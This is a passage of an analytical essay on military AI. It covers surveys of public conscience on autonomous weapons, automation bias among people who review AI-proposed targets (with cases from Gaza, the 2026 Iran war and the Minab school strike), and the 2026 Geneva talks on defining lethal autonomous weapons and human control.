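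Warnings about malfunctioning robots may win campaigners the most support now, but that support could disappear if the machines improve. *Algorithmic Aversion* recommends combining these warnings with moral arguments. It also cautions that the public may come to demand autonomous weapons if they prove more accurate than people.

### Whose conscience

Most of these respondents were safe from war when they answered. The nine-country study did not include Ukraine or other active war zones, and none of the other surveys seems to have covered Gaza or Sudan. Someone who hears drones every night may fear a machine's mistakes more than a respondent in Madrid does, or may want any weapon that would stop the next attack.

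A 2015 poll by the Open Roboethics Institute asked people to imagine their country using weapons in an attack and to imagine being attacked themselves. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports that 71 percent would rather their country used remotely operated weapons than autonomous ones, and 60 percent would rather face remotely operated weapons in an attack. The preference for a human operator was therefore weaker when people imagined themselves as the target, though answers about an imagined attack are weak evidence of what people would prefer if they had lived through one.

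Soldiers are also largely missing from these surveys, although they would use the weapons and face them. Carpenter (2013), in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*, found that serving and former members of the armed forces were more opposed than the general public. *Survey widespread opposition killer robots* (2013) reports that 73 percent of those on active duty disapproved. That figure is imprecise, because a survey of the general public reaches few serving soldiers, and it is more than a decade old. Soldiers who have since fought with or against AI-guided drones may think differently.

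Researchers would get better evidence of public conscience by following the same people for several years, including soldiers and people who live under attack. They would give participants the best arguments on each side and time to discuss them, then ask separately whether an army should use a particular weapon and whether states should ban it. They would also test whether people accept more danger to foreign civilians to protect their own troops, because an answer that changes with the victims' nationality is hard to call a dictate of conscience.

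What people do is evidence of the public conscience, as well as how they answer survey questions. Parliaments can pass laws against a weapon, engineers can refuse to build it, and officers can refuse to use it even when it would help them. If most people in many countries still rejected autonomous attacks on human beings after learning that the machines made fewer mistakes, and their governments acted accordingly, campaigners would have a strong case under the Martens Clause. The experiments so far suggest instead that greater accuracy weakens this opposition, at least among people choosing between two drones.

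## Whether supervising humans really exercise judgement

People who want a human to control a weapon presumably picture someone who would notice a mistake and prevent it. The ICRC relies on such a person when it asks for supervision, and so does the Pentagon when it asks for human judgement. An operator who approves whatever the software proposes gives a court someone to blame but does not protect the people in a building that the software has wrongly marked as a target.

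Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, is called algorithm aversion. Even unbiased reviewers can fail because of how an army has arranged their work.

### How a review can fail

Suppose a decision-support system identifies a warehouse as a rocket storage site and sends the proposed target to an analyst, who can approve or reject it. Her review protects people only if she would reject the target when the software is wrong.

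A supervisor with twenty seconds to review a target can check that the marker is on the right building, but she can't find out who has used it this month. Ten minutes would help, though less if she has to review fifty buildings a day. After forty-nine correct recommendations she will probably check the fiftieth less carefully, so good software can be harder to supervise than mediocre software. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments in which people over-relied more on automation that was always highly accurate than on automation whose accuracy varied.

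The analyst also needs information that the software did not use. If she has only the same satellite image and the same old report, she can check whether the software misread them, but even with more time she won't learn from them that the warehouse has since become a school.

The analyst's screen may hide how the software reached its answer. Davidovic describes an AI agent that receives a radar reading of 45 miles an hour and a camera reading of 38, and treats them as the same vehicle. The agent may well be right, but if there were two vehicles, the analyst sees only one and has no reason to ask about the other. Language models also present their conclusions in fluent prose. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that this fluency may make automation bias worse, although the paper focuses on fields such as healthcare and education rather than targeting.

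Finally, the analyst works for people who want targets. Approving a target is easier if she has to justify only her rejections. During the war with Iran, Noah Sylvia of the British defence institute RUSI said in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that commanders were "facing a greater pressure to create targets more quickly". An army might order its analysts to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues regard that as the organisation's error rather than the individual's, and a psychological test of the analyst would not reveal it.

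### Experiments on automation bias

The largest experiment with a military task dates from 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. Participants learned to tell the two apart by the shape of their wings, wing tips and tails. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with either ten or seven seconds for each.

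In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either thoroughly tested or still being tested. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

People changed their answer after 23 percent of the recommendations. The estimated chance of switching to follow the AI was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those who knew a little more, and 16 percent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, their main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also got about 53 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by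 taking advice.

Two simulations published in 2024 came closer to the decision to kill. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants identified enemies and civilian allies, and a robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. The random advice cut their accuracy by about 20 percent. They were less willing to change their minds after identifying someone as a civilian than as an enemy, so they resisted the robot more when following it meant killing.

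In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
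|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when its advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when it was still being tested, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' greater trust in the tested adviser is a better sign of judgement than their low rate of error, because a stubborn person would also rarely follow bad advice.

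The results are encouraging, but they do not show that military training made the difference. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, knew more about AI, and took the test three years later. The statistical estimates adjust for some of these differences but cannot rule out others. The cadets had also volunteered, and they looked at pictures of aircraft for a small amount of course credit, with no commander waiting for an answer.

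Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. This is poor evidence of algorithm aversion, because the count seems to include participants who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer.

Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they recommend similar tests with mid- and late-career officers. No published experiment seems to have had serving officers review targets proposed by a language model, although armed forces already use such models.

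### Air defence crews

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery received no signal identifying the plane as friendly. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy jet after the system reported a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

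These deaths and the false identifications are well documented, but how much the crews' trust contributed is less certain. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid, in units that normally defaulted to the automated settings. A sceptical crew might have held fire, but it might also have fired, because a missile appeared to be approaching and there was no friendly signal.

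In their 2021 study *Meaning-less Human Control*, Ingvild Bode and the political scientist Tom Watts examined 28 air defence systems and several well-known accidents. They concluded that operators must understand how the system selects targets, know enough about what is happening around them, and be able to question the system's conclusion, and that automation tends to take away all three. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* cites them on weapons so fast that their controllers feel outpaced and overwhelmed. Because Bode and Watts chose cases that ended in disaster, their study shows how supervision can fail but not how often.

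The crew of the *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake when they shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the plane correctly, but the crew rejected the identification. So simply telling crews to distrust their machines would be a poor remedy. They need a way to find out whether they or the machine is mistaken, and a minute may be too short for that.

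### Gaza

Israel's military has used two decision-support systems in Gaza in the war that began in October 2023. The Gospel proposes buildings to attack, and Lavender helps analysts search for suspected fighters. Kahn and colleagues treat the use of both as established, but how people reviewed the recommendations is disputed.

The best-known allegations come from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for *+972 Magazine* in April 2024. One of them said he had spent about twenty seconds on each person Lavender marked. The officers said that the main check was whether the target was a man, and that the army had allowed wide use of Lavender after finding it right about 90 percent of the time in a sample of several hundred names.

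If that account is accurate, the review could have caught very few errors. Nearly everyone on a list of suspected fighters would be male, including those the system had marked by mistake, so checking a target's sex would rarely reveal a mistake.

The army denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions and the army's own rules. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, they say Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

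A commander who accepts a given level of confidence is exercising judgement about a whole category of people, but someone still has to find out whether a particular man is a fighter. Neither side has published evidence of how that was done. Abraham's sources were anonymous, though they described their own conduct unfavourably. The army has not released records of how long reviews took or how often analysts rejected a name.

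### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners relied on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports and can suggest targets. According to US Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of these strikes.

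This pace was unusual even by recent standards. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, calculates that Israel struck about 1,900 targets in a typical four-day period early in the Gaza war. The United States and Israel together hit more than twice as many in the first four days in Iran. After three weeks, the American campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate reported by Al-Monitor (2026).

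Rudaw reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said preparing a thousand targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003 and one person two weeks in 2026. Assuming a 40-hour week, the work per target fell from between 50 and 100 hours to about five minutes. Palantir sells the software, and Sankar's figures cover preparing targets, not the review that follows. Even so, they suggest that targets could easily be proposed faster than people can check them.

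The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says officers are supposed to review every target before a strike. The Pentagon has not published how long these reviews take. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the time available for review was "exceedingly small", but gave no figures (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed.

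On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Amnesty International puts the dead at 156, including more than 120 children. Iranian state media, quoted by the Californian broadcaster KEYT, reported 182. Amnesty found that guided weapons had struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit. By late November the Pentagon had not released its investigation.

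Most accounts trace the strike to an outdated record. Bloomberg found that military databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Available satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Iranian business listings included the school. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

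*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the checks that such a target would normally pass. Military lawyers scrutinise Central Command's target list, which has been compiled over decades. In the last day or two before a strike, reviewers look at each target again, and if something seems odd they can ask for software to compare old and new images. Without that comparison, reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the record, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for it.

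Accounts differ on AI's role in the mistake. American officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who maintained the list. O'Connor wrote in November that over-reliance on AI reportedly contributed, along with ignored warnings. An official quoted by KEYT said the failures went back years and involved possible missteps at several levels.

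Minab is therefore weak evidence that software chose a school, but much better evidence that several layers of human reviewers can approve a wrong target when they all rely on the same outdated record. AI may have made this more likely by giving reviewers more targets to check, but only the unpublished investigation could show whether it did.

In an earlier case, software seems to have played a more direct part. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, an American helicopter attacked a vehicle carrying three farm labourers. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*, citing a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson, that Maven detected the vehicle after people had missed it, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of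 a second review. If Manson's account is right, Maven found a real vehicle, and the fatal mistake was the human judgement about who was in it.

Shabibi's investigation also found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm, which rose after the software was introduced. The number of strikes that used Maven is secret, so the investigation does not show that the software caused the increase.

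### What careful review would cost

The effect of a review depends on how many wrong targets the reviewers catch and how long they take. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them are wrong, and the reviewers never reject a sound target. The catch rates and times below are invented.

| | Hurried review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Time per target | 1 minute | 1 hour |
| Wrong targets caught | 20 | 80 |
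| Wrong targets approved | 80 | 20 |
| Total staff time | 17 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Eight-hour shifts | About 2 | 125 |

Careful review prevents 60 more wrongful attacks and takes 983 more hours. That is about 16 hours, or two working days, for each attack prevented, which seems a modest amount of time.

Spending an hour checking each target also seems feasible. At the pace CSIS estimated for the Iran campaign, it would take roughly 40 to 60 people working eight-hour shifts. Kahn and colleagues note that an American targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq needed more than 2,000 staff, and that a later unit achieved comparable performance with Maven and 20 staff. An army that frees up so many staff could assign a few dozen of them to checking targets.

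Adding more hurried reviews may take less time, but it helps little when the reviewers miss the same errors, as people who look at the same screen and the same database tend to do. If seven people each spent a minute on every target and each independently caught a fifth of the remaining errors, only about 21 wrong targets would get through, and the work would take less than 120 hours. If the other six caught only what the first had already caught, 80 would get through.

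Better software can reduce the number of wrong targets that get through even if it makes reviewers less careful, but only if its error rate falls far enough. Suppose a system gets 10 percent of 1,000 targets wrong and its reviewers catch four fifths of the errors, so 20 wrong targets get through. If an improved system gets only 1 percent wrong, but its reviewers relax and catch only a fifth of the errors, 8 get through. If the error rate falls only to 5 percent and reviewers relax just as much, 40 get through, twice as many as before. Armies would need to measure both the system's error rate and the share of errors reviewers catch to know whether better software had helped.

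### Training, design and limits on volume

Supporters of decision-support systems can reply that most of these failures come from how an army uses the software, and that the army can restore human judgement with better training, better screens and fewer targets per reviewer.

The West Point results suggest that people can learn to match their trust to how well a system has been tested, which gives this reply some support. But practice with a flawed system could make their trust less accurate. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a set of experiments outside the military, people who had classified images with the help of a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. Training would therefore have to include many cases in which the software is wrong, with an instructor who knows the right answer.

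Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the most effective screen designs make users think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can lead people to trust the software more than they should. A screen that made the analyst record her own assessment of the warehouse before showing her the software's would probably help more than a paragraph explaining the score.

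Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system after Minab. According to The Yeshiva World, Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in civilian use. Central Command also draws on more public information and rechecks planned targets before a strike. The Decoder reports that some experts favour automatically checking targets against services such as Google Maps.

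These changes address what seems to have gone wrong at Minab, because they give reviewers information that the old record did not contain. But the Pentagon has published no figures on how many wrong targets the changes have helped reviewers catch. Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases, so an outdated entry may return. Reviewers might also come to assume that a target without a warning flag is sound, which is another form of automation bias, and one that the West Point experiment could not measure.

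Capping the number of targets is the simplest remedy and has the least direct evidence to support it. Twenty reviewers working eight hours can spend an hour on each of 160 targets. If their commander demands 1,000, they have less than ten minutes for each. A cap would make the pace of attacks depend on the number of qualified reviewers.

Albergotti's sources say planners would have selected the Minab compound in advance, probably from a list that had existed for years. A rule could set a minimum review time for fixed targets like this one and allow exceptions for moving ones, since commanders could fairly object that a mobile rocket launcher may be gone in an hour. Without such a rule, hurried review may come to seem normal.

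If a strike caused grave civilian harm, Hudson would also require the military to pause, submit to an independent audit and account for it publicly. This would give senior officers a stronger reason to pay for careful review beforehand, and they may need one. The Decoder quotes Emelia Probasco, a researcher who has studied Maven, as saying that the mechanisms for making sure people examine AI recommendations critically are "underinvested in now".

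### The records that would settle it

Armed forces could collect most of the missing evidence automatically. Targeting software can log when a reviewer opened a file, which documents she read, what she decided and why. Approval rates alone would not be enough, because a rate of 98 percent might mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking it.

To tell the difference, an army could slip known errors into the list, with a safeguard that prevents any attack on them, and count how many its reviewers reject. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by projecting images of fictional weapons onto their X-ray screens. The measured catch rate could then replace the invented ones in the calculation. Analysts working without the software could also review some of the same targets, to show whether the software makes reviews better or worse.

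Investigators would then have to compare these records with what happened on the ground. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" rather than in whether a human or a machine decides. Inspectors with security clearance could publish the totals without identifying any target.

For Gaza, the most useful records would be the review times and the sample behind the reported 90 percent. For Minab, the investigation should show whether any reviewer looked at a recent image of the school and how many other targets that person had to check that day.

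## What states agreed and refused in Geneva

While armed forces were deciding in practice how carefully people check a target, diplomats in Geneva were trying to define what a person must do before an autonomous weapon may attack. In September 2026 the GGE adopted a common text by consensus, which means that Russia, the United States, Israel and China did not block it. In November the same governments could not agree to negotiate a treaty based on it.

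### Three years on one text

The group's mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to draft elements of an instrument. It did not specify whether the instrument would be a treaty, so governments that opposed one could take part. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text", a single draft that he revised as states commented on it. At a United Nations preparatory meeting in September 2026, he said there had been 30 days of formal sessions and many informal consultations over the three years.

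Support for the draft grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 supporting states, including 66 of the CCW's 128 members. Under the consensus rule, however, this majority could not protect the draft from states that disliked parts of it. Those states had most influence in the final week, when everyone else wanted a result.

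Much of the text changed that week. UNODA's document list (2026) includes the chair's new wording for the definition, dated 31 August, and a revised draft report that he circulated on 3 September, the day before the deadline. On Friday evening he "stopped the clock", a diplomatic practice that allows a meeting to continue past its official end. The report is therefore dated 4 September, although Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story, says the agreement came on Saturday.

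### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgement"

Campaigners had asked for "meaningful human control" since 2013. By September 2025 delegates were instead debating "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. "Meaningful" suggests a minimum below which control no longer counts, and "context-appropriate" that the right amount varies and may sometimes be small. The June 2026 draft used only "human judgement and control". In the final week the chair reversed the order, and the adopted report requires "control and human judgement".

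In 2025, Pakistan explained that it took "judgement" to mean deciding whether an attack meets the requirements of distinction, proportionality and precautions. It took "control" to mean the power to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target.

Changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement" means that "human" no longer expressly applies to "control". The text can therefore include "control" without using the phrase "human control", to which American diplomats object, and it keeps "human judgment", the term used in the Pentagon's directive.

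The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript, records the arguments for and against. Israel welcomed the new order. It thought people who read "human judgement and control" as a single concept might infer that someone must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. In its view, people can exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its settings, mission planning and the decision to activate it.

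The United Kingdom also supported the change, for a different reason. Its delegate argued that control by a person is only one of the controls an army applies. Others are built into equipment, such as a software limit that keeps a weapon within a given area, or into the rules for using it. In the delegate's view, humans must make the judgements the law requires, and the army then uses all these measures to carry them out.

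Pakistan replied that people set those software limits too. It feared that "control" alone could be read to mean a machine controlling itself. It also wanted judgement to come first because people judge what the law requires and then use control to carry it out. Norway regarded even "human judgement and control" as a major concession. It disliked the reversal but would accept it if the rest of the text made up for it. Panama said much the same. It added that, after ten years of discussion, human control was neither new nor vague, and that courts would need it to work out who was responsible for a war crime.

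The chair tried to meet these concerns with a sentence stating that humans exercise control "directly or indirectly". This satisfied Greece, which said the sentence made clear who exercises control.

### Acting on a judgement after launch

Another clause in the same paragraph mattered more than the order of the words. The chair's draft allowed human beings to exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine", from the anticipated effects of the attack, that it will comply with the law. Pakistan pointed out that a state could meet this condition with an honest assessment before launch, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act.

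Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this seemed to demand constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and nobody would have time to intervene meaningfully.

Norway read Ireland's proposal differently, arguing that if the law requires a judgement at some point, a person must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. For an incoming missile three seconds away, the relevant judgement was made earlier, when someone switched on the defence system. For a weapon that flies for hours, the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I may require a new assessment as circumstances change, and a person would then need a way to act on it.

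Canada could accept the new order if the draft still had a person determine that the attack would be lawful. Israel thought even this went too far, because it might require a person to decide about each use. Israel wanted the paragraph to cover the legal result and leave open how an army reached it.

The ICRC agreed with several governments that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. It requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack. An artillery crew, for example, cannot control a shell in flight but controls its effects by choosing where and when it lands. This answers the complaint that human control must mean steering the weapon or watching it all the time. But the standard is demanding for a weapon that chooses its own target, because the user does not know where or when it will explode.

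### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the adopted definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be able to find, choose and attack a target with fatal results, and to do so without its operator stepping in.

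The condition about loss of life is new. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the draft of December 2025, covered any weapon that could identify, select and engage a target by itself. The new condition seems to exclude a system that only jams a radar. But the definition still depends on what a weapon can do. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded hours before the adoption that the group had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. A gun that an army bought to shoot down missiles would therefore appear to qualify if it could also kill a pilot.

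The chair recorded a second understanding, about targets. The definition makes an exception for attacks in which the planners have picked out a "specific group of targets", such as one formation of vehicles. If the planners choose only a category, such as enemy tanks, and leave the weapon to find examples of it, the weapon is autonomous. The American directive draws the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in almost the same place.

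Sari calls the definition a mixed success. Earlier drafts spoke of "functionally integrated" components, roughly those a weapon needs to work. Under that wording, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording, "operating together", is looser. In a modern network, one drone may spot a vehicle, software elsewhere may classify it and any of several launchers may fire, in a combination that nobody fixed in advance. Sari thinks the drone and the software could then count as parts of a weapon and need a legal review under Article 36. The chair said the new wording meant the same as the old and only avoided a term that delegations understood in different ways.

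Even so, agreement on a definition this broad is an achievement. Britain and China once used much narrower definitions, but could not now use them to keep existing weapons out of the discussion. The chair, however, called it a working definition, and Türkiye said the report leaves room for different understandings later.

### What the final week removed

The Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 compared the final report with the 5 June draft and found that many of the draft's safeguards were missing (*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나*, 2026).

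| Subject | Draft of June 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseeable effects | No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires | Deleted |
| Production and transfer | No making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring of weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Deleted |
| Understanding the weapon | It must be sufficiently predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | All four terms deleted; the use and anticipated effects must be capable of being understood |
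| Number of attacks | A limit on how many the weapon may carry out by itself | Deleted |
| Changes to targets or mission | No substantial change unless a person makes or authorises it | Deleted, though weaker wording may remain |
| Later modifications | A review if they affect how the weapon finds, selects or attacks targets | Deleted |
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |

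The most important provision lost from the text was the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects, which the ICRC had asked states in August to keep. Israel wanted to remove the word "anticipated". It argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the available information, and that an attack is not unlawful just because the user could not foresee what the weapon itself would do. The United States said the ban duplicated another paragraph, which required states to follow international law when using these weapons. Austria replied that the ban had long been in the text without objection and fully reflected existing law.

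The American argument has some merit as a point of drafting. Lawyers tend to assume that each clause in a text adds something, so they can later mistake a repetition for a new duty. But the deleted clause was more useful to an officer than the duty to obey the law, which applies to every weapon, because it identified the feature that makes some autonomous weapons hard to use lawfully.

Russia, India and Israel complained that "traceable" and "explainable" were unclear. A University of Nottingham representative offered definitions, including one of traceability as recording and preserving a weapon's inputs and actions so that investigators could reconstruct them. Türkiye said that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. The delegates had two days, and could probably have narrowed such a dispute with another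 month of drafting.

It is less clear whether the clause on mission changes was deleted. Hankyoreh 21 reports that it was. Yet hours before the adoption, Türkiye was still stating for the record that it read paragraph 36(d) as allowing a weapon to act by itself within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". The two accounts could both be true if delegates replaced the clause with something weaker. Israel had suggested prohibiting only changes that would violate IHL, without requiring a person to approve them.

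The report kept a list of practical measures for exercising control and judgement. The version that delegates discussed that week covered the types of target, how long and over what area the weapon operates, and the scale of the operation. Pakistan also counted the ability to deactivate the weapon as a form of control that only people exercise. The ICRC regarded the measures as a bare minimum, since they set no numerical limits and reflected what armies already did. Israel, the United States and South Korea saw them as examples that a state might choose from. The chair's introduction to the list made the measures neither mandatory nor optional, which Norway thought "quite clever".

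### Air defence and a drone that hunts radars

Suppose sixty drones are attacking a port city, and its defenders set a gun to fire automatically for forty minutes, only at fast objects coming in from the sea. An officer can switch it off if an airliner strays into the area. The gun probably falls within the definition, because it could kill a pilot. The defenders have still exercised judgement by choosing the targets, the sector and the time, and they can control the gun's effects although nobody approves each shot.

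Under the adopted text, this crew would therefore have to do little that a competent crew does not do already. Deleting the limit on the number of attacks might even help them, since a limit of twenty would have made the gun pause a third of the way through the raid until somebody renewed its authority. Norway, which wanted to keep such limits, saw that renewal as a practical way to check that the weapon was still doing what its commander intended.

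Suppose an officer releases a drone to search for enemy radars for six hours, over an area 100 kilometres across that contains several towns. It has no data link. She has chosen a category of target and left the drone to find an example, so the weapon is autonomous under the chair's reading. If she had sent it after three radars her analysts had already located, the exception for a specific group of targets might apply. This is awkward, because the definition is supposed to depend on what the drone can do, which is the same in both cases.

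The June draft would have required the officer to ask whether she could anticipate and limit the drone's effects. She could not recall it during its six hours over inhabited country, so the answer would often have been no. She would then have had to shorten the flight, choose an emptier area or use a drone with a data link. Under the adopted report she must still obey IHL, and the ICRC would say that IHL already requires all this. But a government that shared Israel's view could accept a reasonable assessment at launch as sufficient. If a bus later stopped beside the radar, the officer would have shown care in Pakistan's sense but would be unable to act.

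If the radar stopped transmitting, the drone's software might switch to targeting a nearby generator truck. The June draft's clause on mission changes would have required a person to authorise the switch. Türkiye would let the drone switch targets without that approval if someone had included such trucks in the mission before launch.

The final text is therefore easiest to defend for the gun, whose users can see the battle and switch the gun off. The deletions matter far more for the drone, whose user can do nothing after launch. Singapore's example was a good reason not to require human intervention within seconds, but it doesn't justify exempting a weapon when six hours are available.

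### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE recommended that the CCW's Review Conference, a meeting of all its members that takes place about every five years, endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the work would continue. Austria told the preparatory meeting that the result was well below its expectations because a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute". Austria still wanted to negotiate on the basis of the report, and warned that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

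Human Rights Watch also accepted the report as a sufficient foundation for negotiations, though it wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text did not fully reflect the progress states had made. The organization called the November conference a decisive moment.

Seven countries, including Brazil, Mexico and Austria, led the calls for states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of supporters at 98. Others cite more than 120, probably because they include calls for a treaty that governments have made elsewhere. The 70 or so states from the summer had answered a narrower question, whether this draft was a good enough basis for negotiations.

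The talks ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account that an overwhelming majority had wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition.

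The conference instead told the GGE to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the group will work on the instrument until 2028 and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

This goes a little further than the previous mandate, because the group will draft an instrument, not just possible elements of one. The verb does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted that convention five years later. But the Assembly had said from the start that it wanted a convention, while the GGE has no such instruction. Any state that opposes a treaty can also block a recommendation for one.

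The Swiss law professor Andreas Ziegler (2026) summed up the outcome in his title, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC had warned during the conference that states "must act now" to preserve meaningful human control. Two more years without a commitment to a treaty is a poor result when measured against that appeal or Austria's warning about further discussion. Supporters of the process can at least say that Russia and the United States are still taking part and have accepted that there will be some kind of document.

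### Votes in the General Assembly

Support for limits looks much stronger where no state has a veto. In November 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States, which had voted for the first such resolution in 2023, voted against this one, as did Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

The full Assembly then adopted the text as resolution 80/57. It reaffirms that states must not use any weapon that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, and it welcomes the GGE's work. It also recognises that new technologies could help to protect civilians "in certain circumstances", a point the United States has made in Geneva.

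Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, but a majority could use the Assembly to start treaty negotiations that no single government could stop. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that taking the subject to another forum would be counterproductive. The threat of such a move may be one reason opponents of a treaty have kept agreeing to new mandates in Geneva.

### Shared values or empty words

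One can read the September report as real convergence. In 2014 governments could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was, and they now have a definition that covers weapons already in use. They accept that IHL applies to these weapons, that complying with it requires both control and human judgement, and that somebody must be able to understand what a weapon is likely to do. No state argued in the final week that a machine could make the legal judgements by itself. Israel asked for the most deletions among the speakers on the human role, but even it described ways for people to exercise judgement beforehand.

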